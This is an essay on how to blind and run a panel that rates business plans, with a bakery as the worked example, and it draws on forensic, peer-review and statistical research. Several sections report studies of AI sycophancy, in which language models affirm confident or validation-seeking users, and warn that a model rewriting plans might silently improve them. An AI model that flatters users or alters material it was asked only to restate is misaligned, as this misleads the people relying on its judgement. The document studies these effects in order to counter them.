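Authors in the 2023 experiment had nothing to gain by lying, but only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected decisions. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* proves that, under certain conditions, an author does best by ranking her papers honestly. Her total benefit must be the sum of the benefits from each paper, and each further point on a paper's score must be worth at least as much to her as the last.

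A fixed pass mark breaks the second condition. Suppose papers need a 6 to pass and an author's two papers score 9 and 5. If she truthfully ranks the first one higher, only that paper passes. If she falsely ranks the second one higher, the method gives both a 7 and both pass. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, accept that authors might do this and recommend starting with lower-stakes uses.

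ICML 2026 took that approach. According to Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, the senior reviewers who oversee each paper learn roughly how far the adjusted score is from the original, but not in which direction. They can then recruit another reviewer or check the existing reviews without knowing whether the authors rate the paper highly. In May 2026, Su and colleagues expected to report results later that year.

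A panel could copy this by sending the bakery plan to another blinded rater whenever the baker's corrected score is far from the panel's. The panel could also show her view to the original raters after they have recorded a first score, but that raises its own problems.

If the ratings will be used to judge an AI adviser, the analyst should also keep the blinded score separate from any combined score. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, warns that repeated affirmation from AI systems may inflate founders' confidence. If the baker's certainty came from the adviser being tested, a combined score would partly compare the adviser's opinion with itself.

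## Preparing the blinded plan

Striking the baker's opinions out of her own text isn't enough, because her enthusiasm also colours the lines that remain, and raters would wonder what used to fill the gaps. Someone has to rewrite the plan. That person, the rewriter, should not also rate it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Extract the facts. The rewriter lists every fact in the original, copies the figures exactly and asks the planner to explain anything unclear. The planner answers in writing.
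2. Delete the stated view. Verdicts, hopes and predictions go, and a line that mixes fact with opinion shrinks to the fact.
3. Rewrite the rest in a neutral third person, with the topics in the same order for every plan. The planner's own order may show what she is proudest of.
4. Have a second person compare the two versions. This checker first looks for each original fact in the new version, which catches lost facts. The checker then traces each fact in the new version back to the original or to the planner's written answers, which catches added ones.
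5. Test for leakage. People who have not seen the original guess whether the planner was confident or doubtful.

### The bakery plan before and after

The baker's original might read:

> I'm certain my bakery will work. I baked for a hotel for six years, and guests loved my bread. I'll put in €60,000 of savings and easily make €180,000 in sales in the first year. I've signed a five-year lease at a bargain €1,500 a month. The only other bakery nearby closes in June, so customers will flock to me. I want to earn €2,500 a month by the third year. I can afford to lose €40,000 but not my flat. I hope you'll agree that I should resign.

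The blinded version is about as long:

> The planner proposes to leave a job and open a bakery. They baked for a hotel for six years. They would put in €60,000 of savings and have signed a five-year lease at €1,500 a month. They report that the only other bakery nearby closes in June. They assume 120 customers a day in the first year, each spending €5, on 300 days. They want to earn €2,500 a month by the third year. They can afford to lose €40,000 but not their flat.

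| Original | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm certain my bakery will work" | Deleted | It is a verdict on the plan |
| "guests loved my bread" | Deleted | It is other people's praise, and she had no reviews to show for it |
| "I'll put in" | "would put in" | "Will" treats the decision as settled |
| "easily sell €180,000 worth" | Customers, spending and days | "Easily" is a prediction, and her written answers gave the assumptions behind the total |
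| "a bargain €1,500" | "€1,500" | Raters can judge the rent themselves |
| "closes in June" | "They report that" added | Nobody has checked the claim |
| "so customers will flock to me" | Deleted | It is a prediction |
| "I hope you'll agree that I should resign" | "proposes to leave a job" | The hope goes, but resigning is part of the plan |
| "I" and "my" | "The planner", "they" and "their" | The third person removes her voice, and "they" also hides her sex |
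| Sales straight after savings | Sales after the competitor | Every plan follows the same order |

In the blinded version, the baker would still put in €60,000 when she can afford to lose only €40,000. A rewriter who notices this problem can ask whether she already has a rule for when to close, but should not suggest one, because the panel would then rate a better plan than the one she brought.

### Experiments with recast claims

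Recent experiments suggest which of these changes matters most, although they tested language models rather than human raters. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They turned each question into matching claims that varied in how certain the user sounded, which gave 440 prompts in all. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the prompts, and two of these models also scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

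Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to claims scored higher, by an estimated 24 percentage points. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty. The researchers' statistical model gave estimates of −0.14 for a plain statement, 0.72 for a belief and 0.82 for a conviction, so nearly all of the rise came between the plain statement and the belief. If people respond in the same way, softening "I'm certain" to "I believe" would achieve very little.

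The gap between questions and claims comes partly from the scoring, which counted excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement. A question gives the model much less to agree with. Comparing different ways of treating the same claims is more useful. Higher numbers in the table mean more sycophancy. Each column comes from a separate analysis, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment | All claims | First-person claims |
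|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| The model recasts the claim as a question, then answers | 0.16 | Not tested |
| A separate model recasts the claim and passes on only the question | −0.55 | Not tested |
| The model changes "I" to "the user", then answers | Not tested | 1.19 |

The most effective treatment was also the closest to blinding, because it kept the claim from the model that answered. It lowered the estimate by 1.68, compared with 0.62 for the plain instruction. Asking raters to ignore the planner's confidence is the human equivalent of that instruction. Changing "I" to "the user" lowered the estimate by only 0.23, so rewriting a claim as "the planner is certain that the bakery will work", instead of deleting it, would probably be almost as bad as leaving the original.

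Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, instead tested nine open-weight models by adding a line to the user's situation and leaving the rest unchanged. Lines that asked for validation or expressed distress often made the models more affirming, which is a reason to delete the planner's hopes and worries as well as statements of confidence. On open-ended requests for advice, some models affirmed the user in nearly every version, including the neutral one. Blinding can't correct such leniency in a model or a panel, because the leniency doesn't depend on what the planner says about the plan.

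### The leakage test

For the leakage test, the organiser needs blinded plans from planners whose original views are on record, half of them confident and half doubtful. If 80% of the planners were confident, a guesser could be right 80% of the time by always answering "confident". With an equal split, the same strategy would be right only 50% of the time, so 50% correct is the expected result if nothing leaks. The organiser should tell the guessers about the split.

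Suppose 100 people each guess about a different plan. If nothing leaks, the standard error of the share of correct guesses is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 10 points, so anything from 40% to 60% is compatible with pure guessing. A result well below 40% would also point to a leak, since the guessers must be picking up something and misreading it. They might, for example, take careful figures for a sign of doubt.

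A result of 65% is unlikely to be luck, because pure guessing would land at least 15 points from 50%, in either direction, only about 4 times in 1,000. If each guesser either recognises the planner's view or guesses at random, 65% means that they recognised it in 30% of cases, because 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65.

The organiser should then hold the plans back from the panel and find what still reveals the planner's confidence or views. This is easier if each guesser has noted which words prompted the guess. When several guessers cite the same phrase, the rewriter changes it and the organiser repeats the test with new guessers, since the first group now knows what to look for.

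The guessers may instead point to facts that raters need, such as the signed lease. To find out whether the facts or the wording revealed the planners' confidence, a writer can draft a confident plan and a doubtful one from the same set of facts. Two rewriters then blind one each, and the organiser repeats this with other sets of facts. If new guessers can still tell which plan was originally confident, the wording is revealing it, because the facts are identical. If they guess correctly only 50% of the time on these plans but still 65% of the time on the real ones, the facts are revealing the planners' confidence and more rewriting won't help.

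With 100 guesses, a result near 50% is only weak evidence that the blinding worked. If the true rate of correct guesses were 55%, the test would detect it less than one time in five. Halving the margin of error takes 400 guesses. The guesses also need to cover enough plans. Ten guesses about each of ten plans are not 100 independent guesses, because everyone who reads a plan sees the same clues. With a correlation of 0.2 between guesses about the same plan, the margin grows from 9.8 points to 9.8 × √(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 16 points, so even 65% correct could be chance.

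Guessers look for hints, though, which raters have no reason to do, so a leak that guessers notice may not change any ratings. Only an experiment on the ratings can measure the influence that remains.

### What survives the rewriting

A plan's wording can also sway raters, even when it doesn't reveal what the planner thinks of the plan. In an October 2019 paper, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray examined proposals to the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, whose reviewers did not know who the applicants were. Women's proposals still got lower scores than men's. The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for the wording of titles and descriptions. Women tended to use narrow, topic-specific words, and proposals with such words tended to score lower. The wording that predicted higher scores did not predict more innovative work afterwards.

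Nobody randomised the words, so some of the narrow ones may have described narrow projects. The effect of wording also seems to depend on the reviewers. *Gender Differences in Scientific Communication and Their Impact on Grant Funding Decisions* (2020), by the same researchers, compared applications to the Gates Foundation and the US National Institutes of Health from a common pool of American academics. Men and women wrote in consistently different ways, but the same features of the text had very different effects on funding at the two institutions.

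An organiser therefore can't rely on a list of words that impress raters. Describing every plan in equally broad terms is safer. If one baker plans "a neighbourhood food business" and another "a shop for rye sourdough", the rewriter can call both businesses bakeries and list what each would sell. The leakage test would probably miss this difference in breadth, since an unsure planner can write broadly too.

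The planner's choice of detail is harder to neutralise. Suppose the baker describes her oven at length and never mentions the supermarket across the road. Fixed headings at least make the omission visible, because the rewriter has to write "none named" under "other competitors". The rewriter should not look up the supermarket and add it, since the panel would then be rating a better-researched plan. Raters who know the street can still take the supermarket into account.

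Neutral prose also doesn't correct optimistic figures, such as an estimate of 120 customers a day that is too high. But the organiser can tell raters where each figure comes from, for example that the rent is from a signed contract and the number of customers is the planner's own estimate.

### Capping unconfirmed claims

Venture capital firms have the same trouble with founders' figures. Tang, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *DealsFlow*, describe a screening system that a British early-stage fund uses on pitch decks, the slides founders use to seek investment. A language model scores each deck from 0 to 100 in six categories. It also flags whether each category is supported by company records or web pages, or only by the deck.

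Scores for market, finances, demand and differentiation are capped if nothing outside the deck supports them. The cap is 78 for early-stage companies, 70 if the stage is unknown and 60 for growing companies, which should have left more public evidence. A second call to the same model then checks sceptically for contradictions and implausible claims. It can lower a category's score by up to 20 points but cannot raise it. For example, if an early-stage company gets 90 for a market that only its deck describes, the cap reduces this to 78. If the second call then returns 50, the score drops only to 58.

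Tang and colleagues tested the system on 142 investments at least three years old, comparing its overall scores with each investment's total value relative to the money put in. The rank correlation was 0.38 for the model without either safeguard and 0.45 with both. The ceiling alone made almost no difference (0.384 against 0.381), so most of the gain came from the sceptic. Tang and colleagues did not test a sceptic that could also raise scores, so it is unclear whether the rule against raising them mattered.

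Even the 0.45 may be too favorable, because the system searched today's web and the model may already have known what became of some companies. Investments that more than doubled had outside support for 64% of their factual categories, compared with 38% for those the fund wrote off. Early promise could explain that difference, but so could press coverage that came after the companies succeeded.

The study also did not vary how optimistically founders wrote, so it can't show how much their optimism still affected the scores. The model read the original decks, including their promotional language. The rating of the founders counts most toward the total and has no upper limit, although it may well be the rating that a confident manner affects most.

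For a panel, the labels look more useful than the ceilings. A bakery that hasn't opened has little public evidence behind it, and a ceiling would penalise even a sound plan for that. A label such as "lease seen" or "planner's estimate" lets raters decide how far to trust each claim. Somebody still has to check the labels, because reviewers could not confirm 6 of the 48 categories the model had marked as supported, and they could have found support for 7 of the 32 it had marked as unsupported.

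### Using a language model as the rewriter

A language model could rewrite hundreds of plans quickly and in a more consistent style than several people would. But it might also improve the plans. For example, it might take the baker's contradictory figures and write that she "would invest €60,000 while limiting losses to €40,000", which adds a safeguard she never proposed. Weak plans have more flaws to fix, so such edits would probably raise their scores most and make them harder to tell from strong plans.

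DealsFlow gives some idea of how often a model makes errors of this kind. Two analysts checked 240 claims in 20 reports that the system had written about new applications. The cited source fully supported 84% of the claims, but 14 of the reports needed at least one correction. Twelve of the 29 corrections qualified claims that were overstated or only partly supported, and six added important issues that the report had left out. Assessing a company is a different task from rewriting a plan neutrally, so the error rate may not carry over. Checking also takes up part of the time saved. The analysts spent about 19 minutes on each application with the system, half of it on verifying and correcting, compared with 45 minutes without it.

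A model given the original plan also sees the planner's opinion and may be swayed by it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which models from seven families, told only that the user believed a wrong answer, agreed with it 64% of the time on average. It is therefore safer for a person to list the facts without the planner's stated view and give the model only that list. The person should instruct the model to add nothing, leave contradictions as they are, and write "not stated" under any heading that has no facts.

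A person still needs to compare the two versions. The organiser should use the same model and instructions for every plan in a batch, and should not use the AI adviser whose answers the panel will later help to judge. If that adviser misread the lease while rewriting the plan, the raters would work from the same misreading, and its advice would look better than it was.

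## Running the panel

Fingerprint examiners have a problem much like the panel's. They are supposed to judge only whether two prints match, but they often know what the police believe about the suspect. Dror (2025) reports in *Biased and Biasing* that more than 40% of formal requests for an examination mention the suspect's criminal history. Forensic scientists have therefore developed procedures to control what an examiner sees and when, and a panel's organiser can borrow from these procedures.

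### Score first, reveal later

Dror and colleagues showed in 2006 that a story about a case can change an expert's verdict. They gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each examiner had already matched in earlier casework, with a story suggesting that the prints did not match. Most of the examiners contradicted their earlier decision. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites another of Dror's experiments, in which examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

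Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the story. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain much of the 17%, though the two percentages come from different studies, so we can't simply subtract one from the other.

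FBI examiners were "100%" certain that a print from the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, but they were wrong. They had compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each one alone. This invites circular reasoning, because an examiner may find in the crime-scene print features she has just seen in the suspect's.

In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to keep a suspect's print from biasing an examiner's analysis of the crime-scene print. The examiner analyses the crime-scene print and records her analysis and her confidence in it before she sees the suspect's print. An older version let her change her analysis as much as she liked afterwards if she recorded the changes. Dror and colleagues objected that a record makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent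 it. They suggested limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. They also suggested treating changes to confident judgements with more suspicion than changes to tentative ones, for example by having another examiner review them blind.

For the bakery, the blinded plan takes the place of the crime-scene print, and the baker's stated view takes the place of the suspect's. But an examiner can't finish her work without the suspect's print, whereas a rater can score the plan without ever learning what the baker thinks of it. The organiser should therefore reveal the baker's view only if she has a use for the rater's reaction. If she does, the record for one rater might look like this:

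| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score for the blinded plan, then locked | 4 |
| Confidence in that score | Fairly high |
| Main reason | The planner would put in €60,000 but can afford to lose only €40,000 |
| View then revealed | "I'm certain my bakery will work" |
| Second score | 5.5 |
| Reason for the change | "They seem to know what they're doing" |

The 4 is the label, the score that anyone judging advice on the plan should use. The rater gave it before reading the baker's remark, so the remark can't have influenced it. His reason for the 5.5 includes no facts about the bakery, so that score isn't better informed, though it may look that way.

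The change of 1.5 points roughly shows how this rater responds to confidence, although the organiser would need a comparison group to separate that from an ordinary change of mind. His reason for the change can also reveal a mistake in his first reading. Suppose he had written, "I missed that the other bakery closes in June." That fact was in the blinded plan, so his 4 was partly an oversight. The organiser should keep the 4 on record and send the plan to another blinded rater, because a rater who knows the baker's view can't give a blinded score. She doesn't need the limits that Dror and colleagues put on revisions, since no revision replaces the label.

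A rater with several plans should score them all and lock the scores before he sees any planner's view. Otherwise he would learn from the first remark what the organiser is interested in, and might start looking for signs of confidence in the remaining plans. Each rater should also get the plans in a different random order. Medical Xpress' *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen, research finds* (2012) describes a controlled experiment in which physicians gave younger doctors higher grades after grading weak ones. If every rater read a hopeless plan just before the bakery plan, the whole panel might overrate the bakery plan.

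#### Does sequencing work?

Forensic scientists recommended sequencing before they had much evidence that it improves judgements. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the procedure to any kind of expert decision, arguing that the order in which people get information can change their decisions. But *Bias is persistent* (2025) concluded that sequencing case information did not protect criminal risk assessments against contextual bias.

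That result suggests that recording a score first doesn't make a rater immune to what he reads next. The locked score is still safe to use, because raters give it before they see the planner's view. A test of sequencing measures bias in the final judgement, which people reach after seeing everything, while a panel uses their initial one.

Sequencing can also do harm if it holds back information that experts need. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, point to the death of George Floyd, whose pathologist, to avoid bias, declined to watch the video of his arrest before the autopsy. They argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a starting point for the investigation and that nobody should hide them at any stage. For the same reason, raters need the baker's goals, savings and lease from the beginning, and only her opinion of the plan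 can wait until later.

### Whom raters should answer to

In one of the experiments on self-ratings, students who expected to give feedback on poor work scored it more leniently. The organiser should therefore keep raters away from the baker and promise them that she will never see their individual scores. But raters may skim the plan if they aren't accountable to anyone.

In *Effects of Rater Accountability*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) found that raters were more accurate when they had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing. The raters were 247 undergraduates who watched videotaped scenes of four simulated subordinates, in two sessions over two weeks. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by choosing the proportion of good and bad scenes, so they could check the ratings against it.

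Accountability had a drawback in another condition, where the researchers told students that the subordinates' previous ratings had been too low. Students who had to justify their ratings then gave more favourable ones than those who did not. They may have been giving the experimenter what he seemed to want, or they may just have taken the information more seriously. Either way, a hint from the person a panel answers to would move its scores.

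Raters should justify their scores in writing to an organiser who has no stake in the result and gives no sign of what she expects. For example, she shouldn't mention that the last panel was harsh or that the baker has had a difficult year. If the ratings will later be used to judge an AI adviser, someone outside the company that sells it should read the raters' reasons.

The evidence for this advice comes from students who rated behaviour on video. Nobody knows the true score of a business plan, so raters' accuracy can't be tested in the same way. An organiser could approximate the test by planting a few serious mistakes in a practice plan and comparing how many raters find when they have to justify their scores and when they don't.

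### What to tell raters

Warning raters not to let the planner's confidence influence them probably won't work. Dror argues that awareness of a bias does not stop it, and that trying to suppress it can even make it stronger. Courts give a similar instruction when they tell jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence, but *Bias is persistent* cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants in which such evidence still influenced jurors' verdicts. A blinded panel doesn't need the warning, which would also reveal to raters what the organiser is trying to hide.

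A more specific instruction, "consider the opposite", asks people to write down reasons a conclusion might be wrong before they settle on it. This could counteract anchoring by reminding them of reasons for failure that a confident verdict may lead them to overlook. Blinded raters have no verdict to argue against, but the organiser can still ask them to list the plan's weaknesses before they score it.

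In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) told a language model that graded research plans to list weaknesses first, because small models tended to be too lenient. The grader became stricter, and its grades agreed better with those of larger models. This doesn't show that listing weaknesses reduces anchoring in people, and a rater who thinks only about weaknesses could be too harsh. Still, a panel that is equally harsh on every plan can rank them correctly, whereas a planner's confidence can distort the ranking because it raises some scores and not others.

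Freeman and Strömmer suggest a related exercise, in which investigators imagine the same facts with different people involved and ask whether the conclusion would change. A rater who has already seen the baker's view, for example at a live pitch, could ask what score he would give if a planner full of doubts had presented the same figures. That may help a little, but it relies on the rater to notice his own bias, and experts seem to be bad at this, judging by the estate agents who denied using the asking price.

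Written criteria give raters something to judge other than their overall impression. The panel still needs blinding, because the criteria don't remove a planner's opinion from the text.

### A rating form

The research plans that Goel and colleagues studied are a useful precedent, because it is slow and expensive to find out whether a research plan works by carrying it out. For each research goal, a language model extracted ten requirements from a published paper that had pursued that goal. The grader also had seven general guidelines. It checked whether each part of the plan:

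- handled all the criteria
- gave a detailed and specific solution
- had no overlooked flaws
- had a well-justified rationale
- made efficient use of money and effort
- raised no ethical issues
- was consistent with the rest of the plan

For each requirement, the AI grader had to name any guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violated. The requirement counted as satisfied only if it named none. In the researchers' early tests, this gave better-grounded scores than asking directly for a yes-or-no answer or a number.

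They also recruited 25 human experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare pairs of plans for 100 machine-learning goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per judgement. They gave each plan an overall score from 1 to 10 and said which was better on five criteria. The guidelines described what scores meant. An 8, for instance, was a clear plan with only minor mistakes that someone could mostly follow with some further insight.

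The separate criteria mattered because an overall score alone would have hidden that plans from the trained version of the model had become needlessly complicated. Experts preferred these plans in 70% of comparisons overall, but in only 36% for feasibility and 44% for clarity. An overall score could likewise hide that a bakery plan with a thorough marketing section has no realistic way to pay the rent.

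Experts rated 84% of the requirements as at least necessary for a good plan, so the lists were mostly sensible. But they were lenient when they applied them, and tended to accept a requirement as satisfied if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. A form for the bakery should therefore make raters look for a flaw before they can tick a box. The rater who gave the plan a 4 might have filled it in like this:

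| Requirement | Flaws found | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| The planner can bake to a professional standard | None | Yes |
| The plan gives grounds for expecting 120 customers a day | No count of passers-by and no trial sales | No |
| Income could reach €2,500 a month by the third year | No figures for ingredients or wages | No |
| Losses would stay below €40,000 | They would put in €60,000, and there is no rule for when to stop | No |

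Someone who has not seen the baker's original plan should write the requirements, using the goals and limits in the blinded plan. Otherwise the requirements might focus on whatever she was proudest of. The rater then gives an overall score, which shouldn't just be the share of requirements satisfied, because a plan that could lose the baker her flat is unsound even if it meets the other requirements.

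Every point on the overall scale needs a description. In *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), four AI judges scored responses for sycophancy on a five-point scale that described only 1, 3 and 5. The other two points received between 0.8% and 3.3% of the judges' votes, so in practice the scale had three points. Human raters may be less literal, but an organiser who describes only 1, 5 and 10 risks getting mostly those scores, which would hide a modest difference between two plans.

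### Talking, guessing and recognising

Raters who talk before they score are no longer independent. In the Mayfield case, the FBI examiners who verified the match already knew that a colleague had declared it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that verifiers who know the first examiner's conclusion tend to agree with it, so their agreement adds little. Partly for this reason, a court in Oregon refused in April 2024 to admit evidence that a second firearms examiner had confirmed a conclusion.

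On a panel, talking can cost more than it seems to. In the earlier example, the average of 16 independent raters had a standard error of 0.5 points. If discussion makes their errors correlate at 0.3, it becomes

0.5 × √(1 + 15 × 0.3) ≈ 1.17,

which is about what three raters who had never spoken would achieve. It is worse still if one of them has met the baker and mentions how sure she is, because her view then reaches people who never read it. Discussion can also be useful, since one rater may have noticed a problem that the others missed. The organiser can allow it once all the first scores are locked, and record any new scores separately.

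Raters can also guess, or already know, what the study is meant to show. In Keough's audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, an AI judge scored 8,830 responses, and five people checked its scoring of 73 of them. The five didn't know which model had written each response, but they were not blind to the study's hypotheses. Keough was one of them, and three others were members of his family.

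Hiding the models' names protected comparisons between models, because a rater who expected one model to flatter more couldn't tell which responses came from it. It could not protect the overall level of the scores, because a rater who knows that a study is about flattery may look for it in every response. The human raters gave sycophancy scores that were 0.45 points lower on average than the AI judge's. This doesn't suggest that they exaggerated the flattery, but they still could have if the judge was too strict.

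Panel members agreed moderately on whether a response was sycophantic but poorly on how sycophantic it was. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of raters averaged 0.58 for the yes-or-no verdict and 0.21 for the five-point score. The study favoured responses on which the AI judge's votes differed, so these were probably harder to rate than usual. Keough treats the panel only as a consistency check and discloses who was on it, which lets readers discount its ratings.

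In the bakery study, raters who know that the study is about confidence could bias the results in either direction. Some might mark down any plan that sounds assured. Others might refuse to change their score after seeing the baker's remark, in order to look unbiased, which would make her influence seem smaller than it is. The organiser can truthfully tell raters that she is studying how experts rate plans. Once they have finished, she should ask what they thought she was testing before she explains the rest.

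Finally, a rater may recognise the planner. At a large academic conference, concealing authors' names eliminated the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers, according to CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025). The scores still predicted later citations and publications, so reviewers lost little by not knowing who the authors were. A rater who recognises the planner knows whose plan it is despite the blinding, and may also remember how certain she has said she is.

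Even with the planner's name removed, anyone who lives nearby could probably identify a former hotel baker who has leased a shop just as the only other bakery is closing. The organiser should look for raters in other towns, ask each of them after the score is locked whether they think they know the planner, and replace those who do. The organiser should set this rule before seeing any scores, so that she isn't tempted to drop only the raters whose scores are inconvenient. A local rater who knows the street but not the baker would be better still, because raters from elsewhere won't know about the supermarket across the road.

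## Measuring how much influence remains

Blinding takes work, so an organiser may want to check whether her panel needs it. If she has already blinded the plans, she may want to check whether the planner's confidence and views still affect the scores, since the leakage test only shows what people can guess when they look for hints. She can answer both questions with the same kind of experiment, by randomly assigning raters to different versions of a plan and comparing the scores.

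### Three versions of one plan

To find out whether the panel needs blinding, the organiser makes three versions of the blinded bakery plan that differ only in one added sentence, always in the same place. The sentence is "I'm certain this will work" in the confident version and "I doubt that this will work" in the doubtful one. The neutral version has "I finished writing this in March", so that it also contains a personal remark. She repeats this with many other plans, because the result for the bakery might depend on something peculiar to it.

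Each rater should see only one version of a given plan. A rater who saw two would notice that only the remark had changed, guess the purpose, and perhaps give both the same score to be consistent. The same rater can still read the confident version of the bakery plan and the doubtful version of a florist's plan. If each rater gets equal numbers of each version, a strict rater lowers the average scores of all versions equally.

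Each rater also has to score every plan he receives on every criterion. In the business-idea study by Hirota and colleagues, experts first scored how specific an idea was, and skipped the other criteria if it was too vague. Skipping saves time in ordinary screening but could bias the results of this experiment. If stated confidence helped some weak plans pass the first stage, their low scores on the other criteria would lower the confident version's average and hide the influence.

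To test the blinding, raters can score the matched pairs from the leakage test. The confident and doubtful originals in each pair contained the same facts, so any difference between the scores of their rewritten versions that is larger than chance would produce is influence that survived the rewriting.

Medical researchers have run similar experiments on "spin", wording that makes a treatment sound better than the results show. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), 300 clinicians each read one abstract of a cancer trial, either the original with spin or a version rewritten without it. Those who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). This difference corresponds to β rather than 2β, because it compares a promotional version with a plain one. Those who read the spin also rated the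 trial 0.59 points *less* rigorous, so they may have been suspicious of the abstract and still believed some of it.

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) tested news stories on patients and caregivers in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*. Stories about pre-clinical research received average ratings of 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without. This gap is more than twice the gap among clinicians, but the two groups also read different texts, so expertise may not be the reason.

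A Japanese trial found no such problem. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, report that primary care doctors judged summaries soundly whether or not the conclusion overstated the results. But the researchers made sure each summary included the main results, so the doctors could check the conclusion against them. They also asked how valid the conclusion was, and an overstated conclusion deserves a lower mark on that question. The organiser should therefore ask how sound the plan is, not whether the baker is right about it.

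She can learn more by comparing what raters write. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment in which 210 journal reviewers read one of two versions of a study. The versions differed only in how they described the main finding. When the finding was positive, reviewers scored the methods higher and noticed fewer errors. If raters likewise list fewer flaws in the confident version of a plan, the remark has affected how they read the plan as well as how they score it.

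### Why revisions are a weaker test

Each rater could instead score the blinded plan, see the baker's remark and then score the plan again, which would require fewer raters. Because the same person scores the same plan twice, the rater's strictness and the plan's quality don't affect the difference between the scores. But *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) describes experiments in which this approach sometimes gave the same result as comparing separate groups and sometimes did not.

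They could easily differ here. The rater has finished reading the plan before he sees the remark, so it can't affect his first reading. The remark is also the only new material, so he can easily guess the purpose, which could bias his second score in either direction. Some raters would change their scores on a second look even without a remark.

*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) shows why a comparison group matters. In the experiment, 108 researchers reviewed an invented paper. Half saw an animated graph stuck on its first frame, which made the results look weak. After these reviewers had scored the paper, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working graph and let them revise. The other half saw the working graph from the start.

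The first half gave an average overall score of 5.52 before the correction and 5.91 after it, while the comparison group gave 6.04. Revision thus closed about three quarters of the gap, and chance could easily explain the rest. Yet only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score at all. Without the comparison group, this would have looked like stubbornness. (The study was small enough to miss a modest amount of it.)

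A good revision test of the baker's remark would need one group that sees the remark from the start and another that scores the plan twice without seeing it. Setting up these groups is most of the work of the randomised experiment, so the organiser may as well run that instead.

### From two averages to a regression

The simplest estimate of β is half the difference between two averages:

β = (average confident score − average doubtful score) / 2

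If the confident versions average 5.4 and the doubtful ones 4.9, β is 0.25. A regression gives a more precise estimate when some raters have, by chance or because someone dropped out, scored more confident versions than doubtful ones:

Rᵢⱼ = α + βsᵢⱼ + pᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ

- Rᵢⱼ is the score that rater j gives plan i.
- α is the average score of a neutral version.
- sᵢⱼ is the stated view in the version that rater j read: −1 for doubt, 0 for neutral and +1 for confidence.
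- β is the influence coefficient.
- pᵢ is how far plan i scores above or below the average plan, whatever the remark. Together, α and pᵢ do the job of q in the original model.
- rⱼ is how generous rater j is compared with the average rater.
- eᵢⱼ is whatever remains, such as a misread figure or a bad mood.

The rater term matters because experts' ratings differ so much. The 27 experts in the business-idea study each had at least five years' experience, and they used the same written scoring guide. Hirota and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's α (unrelated to the α above), which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for less agreement than chance would produce. These are the results in two of the three fields.

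| Criterion | Language technology, 12 experts | Materials chemistry, 4 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| User need | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Technical validity, or whether the idea could be built, is probably the closest of these to soundness, and agreement on it was no better than chance in either field.

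Some of the disagreement between experts came from their stable scoring habits. Hirota and colleagues asked language models to predict an expert's judgements after showing them nine earlier scores, either from that expert or from others. On five of the six criteria, the models were better at predicting which ideas the expert would put in the better half when they had seen the expert's own scores. For example, one expert gave an idea for medical-record software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. A model that had seen this expert's earlier scores also gave it a 2, while one that had seen other experts' scores gave it a 4.

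The term rⱼ accounts for how strict an expert is, but if experts value different things in a plan, much of their disagreement stays in eᵢⱼ. The experts agreed more on which ideas belonged in the better half than on exact scores, but these two results are hard to compare. The measure for the better half divides the number of ideas both experts picked by the number either picked. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on that measure and 0 on Krippendorff's α.

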